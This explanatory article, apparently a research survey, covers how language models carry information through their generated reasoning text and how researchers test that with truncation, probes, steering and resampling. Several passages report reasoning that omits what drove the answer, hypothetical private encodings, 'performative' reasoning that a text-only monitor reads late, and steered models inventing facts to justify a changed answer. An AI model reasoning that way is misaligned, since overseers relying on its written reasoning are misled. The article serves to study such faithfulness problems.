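# How to study the information a language model stores in its own generated text

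## What a language model carries from one token to the next

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each new token, the model processes the user's question and everything generated since, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

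Many current models generate a long stretch of text, made up of reasoning tokens, before they answer. The reasoning tokens and the answer together form a trace. Generating reasoning tokens raises accuracy on hard problems in mathematics and logic, so the model must be using them in some way. The text usually reads as a plain account of someone working through the problem, but the model may not get the same information from it as a reader does.

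The procedure fits in two lines:

S(0) = the user's input

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here M is the model, S(k) is the sequence after k generated tokens, and ⊕ means "followed by". M has the same weights in every cycle. Sampling adds chance, but *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats the random seed as part of the input, which makes M a pure function that always returns the same token for the same input.

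### Inside one cycle

M is a transformer, as are essentially all large language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The attention step computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It scores each position's query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values using those weights.

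Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and researchers usually look for hidden states there. The program also stores the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, the residual vector has 2,560 numbers and the cache grows by 136 kilobytes per token.

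Researchers often study these vectors with probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as a carry digit in a sum, from recorded hidden states. If it succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the vector, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. The researcher replaces hidden states in one run with those from another and observes the output. Qasim and colleagues ran a 135-million-parameter model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. This result was guaranteed because everything after the swap depends only on the residual stream. Patching becomes informative when the researcher swaps only part of the residual stream at a layer, such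 as the vector at a single position.

### Text as stored state

Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as state, in the computer science sense of what a process has to keep between steps in order to continue. They propose this description because the text can be an unreliable explanation of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning tokens help the model and read like an explanation, but experiments have repeatedly found that the text omits factors that changed the answer, and models trained to produce irrelevant reasoning text can still answer correctly.

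A whiteboard analogy illustrates what a language model carries from one token to the next. You are in a room with a problem on the board, and every ten seconds your memory resets to the moment you came in. Between resets, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them. You might also start using a private shorthand that an observer could easily misread.

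A second example replaces the language model with a simple function. The Catalan numbers start from C(0) = 1, and each later one is a sum of products of those before it: C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0). Let M be the function that takes the list so far and returns the next number. To get the sixth number, we start with 1 and apply M five times, adding each result to the list, which gives 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The last step uses all five earlier numbers (14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42), but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how 42 was computed.

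The text can omit part of the computation that produced it. For example, a list of Catalan numbers doesn't show the multiplications and additions used to compute them, and a function using a different formula would produce exactly the same list. Another function could compute two numbers per call and write only the second, so half the sequence would never appear.

The text also need not mean the same thing to the model as it does to the reader. Suppose the function subtracts ten from every number it reads, does its calculation, and adds ten before writing. The board now shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. These are all wrong as Catalan numbers, but the process works as well as before, provided it subtracts ten when it reports the answer.

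Both examples are hand-built and prove only that such things are possible. How often trained models do them is an empirical question, and there is a decent argument that they mostly would not. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may lean towards using words in their ordinary sense, because a private code departs from the training data or requires extra computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) accept that a token is a snapshot of part of the state and falls far short of describing the algorithm. But they argue that models imitate written human reasoning, which often does lay out the algorithm, so the text can serve as an explanation even though nothing in the architecture requires it to. Paraphrase tests, which reword a trace and check whether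 the answer stays the same, bear directly on whether models use words in their ordinary sense.

The State over Tokens paper contains no experiments. Its practical yield is a set of four questions about the stored state:

- What determines which results a model externalizes, that is, writes out, at each cycle?
- What information does the state hold at different points in the sequence?
- Is the encoding consistent within one problem, and across different problems?
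- How does information propagate through the sequence?

### Are the tokens the only carrier?

Levy and colleagues call the token sequence the "sole carrier of information between cycles". The KV cache also persists from one cycle to the next and holds far more data than the text, but they argue that it only saves time, because a model that discarded the cache could recompute the same keys and values from the same tokens.

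Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched on all 30 for every model. Working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. They also tried a shortcut, which rebuilds the keys and values from residual vectors without rerunning the sequence. It was exact except in Gemma's sliding-window layers, where attention covers only a recent stretch of text and a key depends on its place in that stretch. With the shortcut, Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Rerunning the full sequence did reproduce Gemma's output, so the error comes from the shortcut. They tested nothing larger than 4 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models, which route each token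 through only some of their weights, but the argument from the architecture does not depend on size.

The tokens and the weights together fix everything that follows, but each cycle also uses intermediate results that the model computed at earlier positions. In *information flow in transformers*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes each layer as having a block of memory with one cell per position. At every layer, the computation for a position writes into its own cell and then reads the cells of all positions up to and including its own. A result that the model worked out at position 12 and never put into words can therefore reach position 50 directly.

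The whiteboard story leaves this out, and Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues correct it in a shorter web version. Before the timer starts, you re-read the board from the beginning and try to predict each word, which rebuilds the mental work that led to it. This makes the analogy accurate, but the person in the room now forgets much less than in the original story.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows that a model can use information that is in its cached states but not in the text. The researchers fixed the text of a conversation's first turn and added a vector representing a concept to the model's hidden states while it processed that text. They then removed the vector and asked, in a second fixed turn, whether anyone had injected a concept. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to 39.9%. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference could reach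 the second turn only through the cached states.

In ordinary use, nobody injects vectors, so processing the tokens again would reproduce the cache exactly. An investigator still needs different interventions to study the text and the cache. Changing a word also changes every hidden state later computed from it, while changing a cached state leaves the text as it was. If changing a word shifts the answer, the investigator can't tell from that whether later positions relied on the word itself or on what the model computed around it.

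### Seventeen bits and forty thousand

The two routes differ greatly in how much information they can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 129,000 carries at most log₂(129,000) ≈ 17 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if every entry was equally likely. Most words in a sentence are fairly predictable and carry much less. A residual vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 40,960 bits, about 2,400 times the token's maximum. As a result, a model has to use tokens to write out its intermediate state or else recompute that state at every position, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*.

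Those 40,960 bits measure only the vector's capacity. Because the vector is a function of the tokens so far, it cannot contain any information that the tokens and the weights do not already determine, but it can contain the results of computation on them. For example, the text "17 × 24" determines 408, but a later step that needs 408 can use it much more easily if the vector already contains the product. Hidden states hold such results, and a reader of the text does not see them until the model outputs some of them as tokens.

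### Why long computations pass through written tokens

Hidden states hold much more information than text, but a model still has reason to write things down because hidden states flow in only one direction, from lower layers to higher ones. When the model computes layer 10 at a new position, it can use only what earlier positions had produced as input to layer 10. The results of layer 30 at those positions already exist, but only layers above 30 can use them. Wang and colleagues call such states "depth-frozen". The restriction comes from training, where it allows the program to process all positions of a text in parallel.

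Information in the network can move to later positions or higher layers, but never to lower layers. After the last layer, it can return to the first only through the sampled token, which becomes input to the next cycle. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a task has 100 steps, each of which needs one layer and the result of the previous step. The model runs out of layers at step 40, however it spreads the work over positions. To continue, it has to put an intermediate result into a token and start again from the first layer. Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, can help because the extra positions add room for parallel work, but they don't add depth.

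"One step per layer" is a simplification, since each layer performs many small operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one interpretable point, such as a written token, and the next. Their upper bounds for Gemma 3 range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts operations slightly differently and gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers: L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each vector and S is the number of tokens in the sequence. For d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, this gives 82 operations per layer. Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers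 but very little with the length of the text.

This argument describes the route a computation takes, but it doesn't show that a given problem needs a long route, because some problems that look sequential can be solved in a few parallel steps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on both kinds of problem. One layer was enough to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. A model with few layers could compose a long series of permutations if it wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps models needed many layers or failed altogether.

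They also proved a general version. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. With T intermediate tokens, it can carry out any computation that a circuit of T gates can. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list results showing that a number of intermediate tokens logarithmic in the input length adds essentially nothing, while a polynomial number lets transformers solve, in one standard idealization, exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

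One limit of the theorems is that the claimed gap depends on a conjecture. As of that August 2026 survey, nobody had proved that polynomial time contains problems outside TC⁰, the slightly larger constant-depth class that bounds transformers with more realistic precision. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved without any conjecture that an L-layer model cannot compose L functions in sequence if heads × head dimension × bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the input length. But for two layers and a million tokens that threshold is about 1.06, and real models exceed it by a factor of tens of thousands. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) has the same criticism of asymptotic bounds, and compares direct answers with written reasoning on ordinary benchmarks. In one case, written reasoning lowered a 7-billion-parameter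 Qwen model's score by 28.7 percentage points on a coding test that is not in the class of problems where the theory predicts no benefit. The theorems also concern only what some setting of the weights could do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, warn that their constructions do not show that training would find such a setting.

The depth argument also does not address the shifted Catalan numbers. It shows that a long enough computation must pass results through tokens, but not whether those tokens mean what they appear to mean.

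### Designs with a second way back

Some newer architectures remove the restriction. The transformer that Wang and colleagues built combines the top-layer vector from the previous position with the sampled token to form the next input, so unwritten results return to the bottom layer and can pass through every layer again. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often produced shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a related design. Replaying the tokens in order with the same feedback would still reproduce every hidden state, so the text remains a sufficient record. However, the depth bound no longer holds, because an unwritten chain of computation can now run the length of the trace.

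Looped transformers, which pass through the same layers several times per token, are a milder case. Fortune (2026) covered reports in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a method of this kind, called recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this is compatible with a two- or threefold rise over the OpenAI models just before Astra. Among open-weight reasoning models, they found none deeper than 17,000 operations and only slow growth over recent years, with Kimi K3 a recent exception. So in most models whose internals researchers can study, long computations still have to pass through the text. Whether this is true of a closed model depends on architectural details that the developer may not have published.

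## Testing whether the answer depends on the generated text

The first step is to check whether the model's answer depends on the text it generates. A long computation has to pass through the text, but many questions don't need one. A model that can answer from the question alone may still write pages of reasoning that store little information it needs to answer. An investigator who searches those pages for intermediate values could find none, or find values that don't affect the answer.

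An answer can depend on the generated text in two ways. A model needs its text if it can't reach the answer without it, and it uses its text if different text would have led to a different answer. A model can use text that it doesn't need, so tests of need and tests of use sometimes give different results.

### Forcing an answer at successive points

The simplest test compares accuracy with and without reasoning on the same questions, but a low token limit can distort the result. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help because the share of wrong answers fell as low as 45% under some prompts, but many traces had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. With 4,096 tokens, the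 share of wrong answers was 85–100%, the same range as without reasoning.

Forced answering shows when the answer becomes available. The investigator cuts a finished trace after some sentence, then adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", for the model to complete. On multiple-choice questions, the investigator can read the probability of each letter. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of answers, from A(0) with no reasoning to A(n) with all of it. The investigator can then plot the share of forced answers that match the final one, averaged over many questions, against position in the trace to see when the final answer becomes predictable. For studying stored state, the model's own final answer is a better target than the correct one, because a trace that ends in a mistake also stores information.

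Researchers disagree about when an answer counts as settled. Suppose the correct answer is D and the forced answers after each of the first six sentences are D, C, C, D, D, D. *Drop the Act* (2026) takes the first point at which the forced answer is correct, which is sentence 1 and may be a lucky guess. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, take the last change, at sentence 4. The last change is safer but sensitive to noise. They found about three brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric problems, so they also smooth the series by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row.

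In Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages include a tool-selection task on which the answer almost never changed, so they are weak evidence about harder reasoning.

### Truncation and corruption tests since 2023

Much of this work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's reasoning traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and plotted how often this answer matched its final one. Each task's score is the area above that curve, so 0 means the answers always matched. The score was 0.44 on algebra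 word problems (AQuA) and 0.02 on easy school science questions (ARC Easy).

In a second test, another model wrote a mistake into one sentence and the original model regenerated everything after it. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order, from 0.52 for AQuA to 0.07 for ARC Easy. The paper also contains early versions of two other tests. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely reduced it.

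Accuracy gains did not reliably show how much a model's answer depended on its generated reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the task had the second-highest truncation score, 0.26. This can happen when reasoning changes many answers but makes about as many wrong as it corrects. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on the reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter one did, as measured by how often reasoning changed its answer. On addition problems, larger models also depended on the reasoning less, and models of every size depended on it more when there were more numbers to add.

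Many later corruption studies edited only some steps of the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that such a test can measure where the answer is written. Corrupting the last third of worked solutions to school math problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the line "The answer is X" and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. When a solution had correct steps but a wrong last line, models of 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly copied the wrong line, while a 32-billion-parameter model almost never did.

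An investigator can avoid this copying by removing the answer line, or by regenerating everything after the edit, as Lanham and colleagues did. Garcia's models were reading solutions from a benchmark, so the copying shows how they treat finished text but may not show how they produce their own. When Garcia checked generation separately, the answer was available early in under 5% of cases.

### Reasoning Theater

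In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied forced answering to two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options.

They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

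- Forced answering, as described above.
- An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position, pools the hidden states with those weights, and predicts a letter. They trained it on traces cut at random points.
- A monitor, which was another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reading only the text so far. It had to name the option the trace was leaning towards, without solving the question itself, or return "N/A".

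On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the first steps, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference between the slopes:

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answering vs. monitor |
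|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning with a large gap "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already available.

The gap compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve. A large value means that the monitor was catching up with a probe that had little room to improve. A value near zero means that both improved at the same rate, which could also happen if the probe stayed well ahead throughout. The monitor was told to prefer "N/A" when in doubt, so its performance started low, and instructing it to answer more readily would probably have shrunk the gap. The main limitation is that the gap measures how much earlier the answer is available than the text reveals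 it, but not whether the later text affects the answer.

The difference between the two question sets is still convincing for DeepSeek-R1, because forced answering, which needs no training, gave almost the same values as the probe. Poor transfer is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux and was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond (67.8%) than on MMLU-Redux (88.0%). For GPT-OSS the contrast is weaker, because the gap on the hard questions is about half as large as on the easy ones.

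Ordinary linear probes, which read one position at a time, reached at most 31.85% on MMLU-Redux. That is close to the 28.24% from an attention probe trained on random labels, and far below the attention probe's 87.98%. The answer is evidently not present in the same form at every token, so a probe has to pool many positions unless the investigator knows which one to read.

The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning early, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30% respectively. So even on questions with a gap near zero, much of the text was unnecessary on average.

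Two further results are consistent with easy questions needing little text. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's average accuracy over the trace was lower, ranging from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion. This agrees with the size trend that Lanham and colleagues found. Traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and corrections per step as the others.

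### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They forced the model to answer after each sentence and measured its confidence in its preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence from the one before. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition math problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the change came in one step. The boundary fell after 43–68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and often after only 13–23% in Gemma 4 26B.

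They had already discarded traces in which the model was right without reasoning or gained little confidence from it. In every remaining trace, the model needed some of the text, but much of the text still came after the boundary. A natural reading is that the boundary is often the sentence where the model first writes down the result, which it can then copy. If so, the answer enters the stored state at the boundary, and what an investigator wants to study comes before it. Many traces also contained guesses before the boundary that the model held with fairly high confidence and later revised.

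To test the text on each side of the boundary, they changed a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a set of hard math problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers survived, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. When they changed 50%, 27% of answers survived changes before the boundary and 72% survived changes after it.

Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they left the correct earlier text in view when they corrupted the later text, but removed everything after the earlier text when they corrupted that. And if corrupting half the later numbers changes 28% of answers, the later text does affect the answer, even though the model can do without it.

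### Decisions that are readable before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether they could predict five small chat models' answers on yes-or-no tasks before the models began reasoning. They took the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, averaged those that preceded "yes" and "no" answers separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on Logical Deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

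A simple probe works here because the position is fixed, whereas in *Reasoning Theater* it failed because it had to work at any point in a long trace.

Cox and colleagues also show that models can use their reasoning even when they don't need it to reach an answer. On the anachronism task, replacing the reasoning with "..." changed 2–14% of answers, so the models rarely needed it, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52–78%.

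To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, they steered the models by adding multiples of that direction to the residual stream at every position after the prompt. This flipped many answers, more than random directions of the same length did. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct reasons and then concluded the opposite. But the steering continued while the models wrote the answer, so part of the effect may have been on the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tried, steering had almost no effect.

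Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They used a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. Steering at the strongest setting flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task flipped none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model generated a justification for setting the volume to 100, then did so.

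These results show that the direction matters to the decision, but not that the model had already decided. The prompt mostly makes clear whether a listed tool fits the request, so a probe that picked up this fit would predict the decision before the model had made it.

### Does early decodability make the later text idle?

Several of the same experiments suggest that the rest of the text still has an effect after the answer becomes decodable.

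A decodable answer can still change. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 of the trace, the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. In the tool-calling study, the early prediction differed from the one at the end of reasoning a little under 20% of the time. Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. In five of six runs that ended with the correct answer, "drive", this model's reading was still "walk" just before the answer. This also suggests that a decodable answer can change, though six runs are very few.

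*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover carry digits along a written arithmetic trace, but the model's answers when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end.

A probe may also be reading something other than the final answer. A trace that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before each name the hidden state must contain what the model needs to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) trained separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer on the same hidden states. It used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles, and probed Qwen3.5-4B just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the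 time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The result reversed on MMLU questions, with Qwen3-8B and a probe that read the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option letter to appear, even before the trace had mentioned any option. Upcoming option letters therefore don't explain why the answer could be decoded early on MMLU, at least in that model. The task, model and probe all changed together, so Han and colleagues could not tell which change reversed the result. Training a second probe to predict the next candidate takes little extra work, and any study that decodes answers from the middle of a trace should include this control.

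Forced answering has a different weakness, because the cut and the answer prompt are off-policy (the model would probably not have stopped there). In the distilled 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced-answer accuracy fell in the second half of the trace while the probe's did not, so a wrong forced answer doesn't prove that the information is missing. The model may also work out the answer in the few steps after the prompt, so a correct forced answer doesn't prove that it had the answer before the cut.

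Early exit is better evidence that the answer doesn't depend on later text, because it removes that text. But a small average loss in accuracy can hide individual traces where the model needed the remaining text. When Scalena and colleagues applied a probe trained on math problems to logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. To test whether a particular later sentence affects the answer, researchers have to replace it and let the model continue, which is how they measure counterfactual importance.

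### Choosing tasks on which the model needs the text

To study stored state, the investigator should choose questions one by one and separately for each model, because a large model may simply recall an answer that a small one has to work out. A question qualifies if the model does no better than guessing over several direct attempts but is reliably right with reasoning. When the model is forced to answer partway through the trace, its answers should also stay near chance for the first part before settling. Changing a value in that part and regenerating everything after it should change the final answer at least some of the time.

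Published studies used looser filters. For one problem set, Garcia kept problems that the model got right at most once in three direct attempts. Scalena and colleagues required a wrong direct answer and a rise in confidence of at least 0.5. DecisionDepth is a good example of a task on which a model needs the text. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8%, which is chance, when answering directly and 51.1% with reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is a reasonable choice for DeepSeek-R1, and most of MMLU is a poor one.

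Selecting questions this way also limits the conclusions. The remaining traces can show what a model stores in its text when its answer depends on that text, but not how often the answer depends on it.

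## Finding the sentences that change the answer by resampling

Forced answering shows when an answer becomes available in a trace, but not which earlier sentences led the model to it. An investigator can find those sentences by resampling, which means cutting the trace just before a sentence and letting the model write many new continuations, called rollouts, each through to an answer. If rollouts that start before the sentence end in different answers from rollouts that start after it, the sentence affects the answer.

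### Scoring a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this idea into a score called counterfactual importance. They work with sentences because a sentence often matches one reasoning step, while a token is too small to interpret and a paragraph may mix several steps. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 rollouts. In each one, the model writes something new in the sentence's place.
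2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and sample 100 more. These rollouts also serve as the "before" set for the next sentence, so each sentence adds only 100.
3. From the first set, keep only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the rollouts that remain with those in the second set, using the KL divergence.

Step 3 is necessary because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a rollout provides little evidence about what happens without that sentence. To compare meanings, the researchers used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. They treated two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8 (vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). This threshold was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements,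 so about half of the replacements counted as different.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p(a) be the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) the share with it. Then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where the sum covers all answers. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat.

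Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 40% without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The score is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 ≈ 0.38 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.33, so the order matters. If an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, q(a) is zero and the score is infinite. Adding a small constant to every answer's count avoids this, but the score then depends on the constant.

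Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that the KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It also rises when the model swaps one irrelevant answer for another. They instead measure a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the share of rollouts that reach the trace's own final answer. Advantage is easier to interpret, but the KL divergence can still be useful for studying stored state, because a swap between irrelevant answers also shows that the text has changed what the model computes.

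### How many rollouts are enough?

Two sets of rollouts will differ by chance even if the sentence does nothing. Because the KL divergence can't be negative, these differences always push the score up. With k possible answers, n rollouts without the sentence and m with it, a sentence with no effect has an expected score of about (k − 1)/2 · (1/n + 1/m). For two answers and 100 rollouts on each side, that is 0.01 nats, which is small next to 0.38. But with five common answers and only 10 rollouts that pass the similarity filter, it is roughly 0.2. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about 10 different replacements.

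Du and colleagues calculated the smallest shift that a single comparison can reliably detect. If the model gives the answer about half the time, 50 rollouts on each side can reliably detect only shifts of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point shift takes about 392 rollouts on each side. By the same formula, 100 on each side can detect a shift of about 20 points.

They also tested this on real traces from small Qwen3 models. They split the 50 rollouts at each point into two halves, used a standard significance test on one half to flag steps that changed the answer, and repeated the test on the other half. Only 10–36% of the flagged steps were flagged again. This share was lowest for the longest traces, where testing hundreds of steps gave many chances for a false alarm.

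Pooling neighboring steps makes the estimates much more precise. If the share of rollouts reaching the answer stays level over 25 steps with 50 rollouts each, all 1,250 rollouts can be used to estimate it. Du and colleagues modeled each trace as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps, and kept the jumps that were very probably larger than 10 percentage points. Of the steps they selected this way on half the data, 97–99% held up on the other half. Because the method looks for jumps, it handles gradual changes poorly. When they simulated a gradual rise over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

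Only 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's traces passed this stricter test with its thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. Such steps are also hard to spot by reading. In one geometry trace, the model twice suspected an error. The share of rollouts reaching the final answer didn't change when the model doubted the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to 94% when it later doubted the coordinates of one point. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out such steps from the text. Without training for the task, even the best model scored only between a ninth and a sixth of the limit set by measurement noise, depending on the problems. Models they trained for it reached about half of the limit on incorrect traces, but only 10–20% on correct ones.

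### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied their procedure to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 competition questions from the MATH dataset, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each question, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. They left out the sentences after the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

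Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below follow a trace about how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | I need the number of bits in 66666 |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | Maybe convert it to decimal first |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula | Each hexadecimal digit is four bits |
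| Active computation | Calculates | 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | Wait, is that always the case? |
| Result consolidation | Collects results | So the number is 419,430 in decimal |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier steps | Let me check my calculations |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | The answer is 19 |

Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16% and expressions of uncertainty 14%.

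The researchers scored the same sentences by forced answering, making the model answer 100 times before and after each sentence and computing the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Calculations had the largest effect by this measure, whereas plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts on counterfactual importance. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems. Attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, which the researchers call receiver heads, also attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

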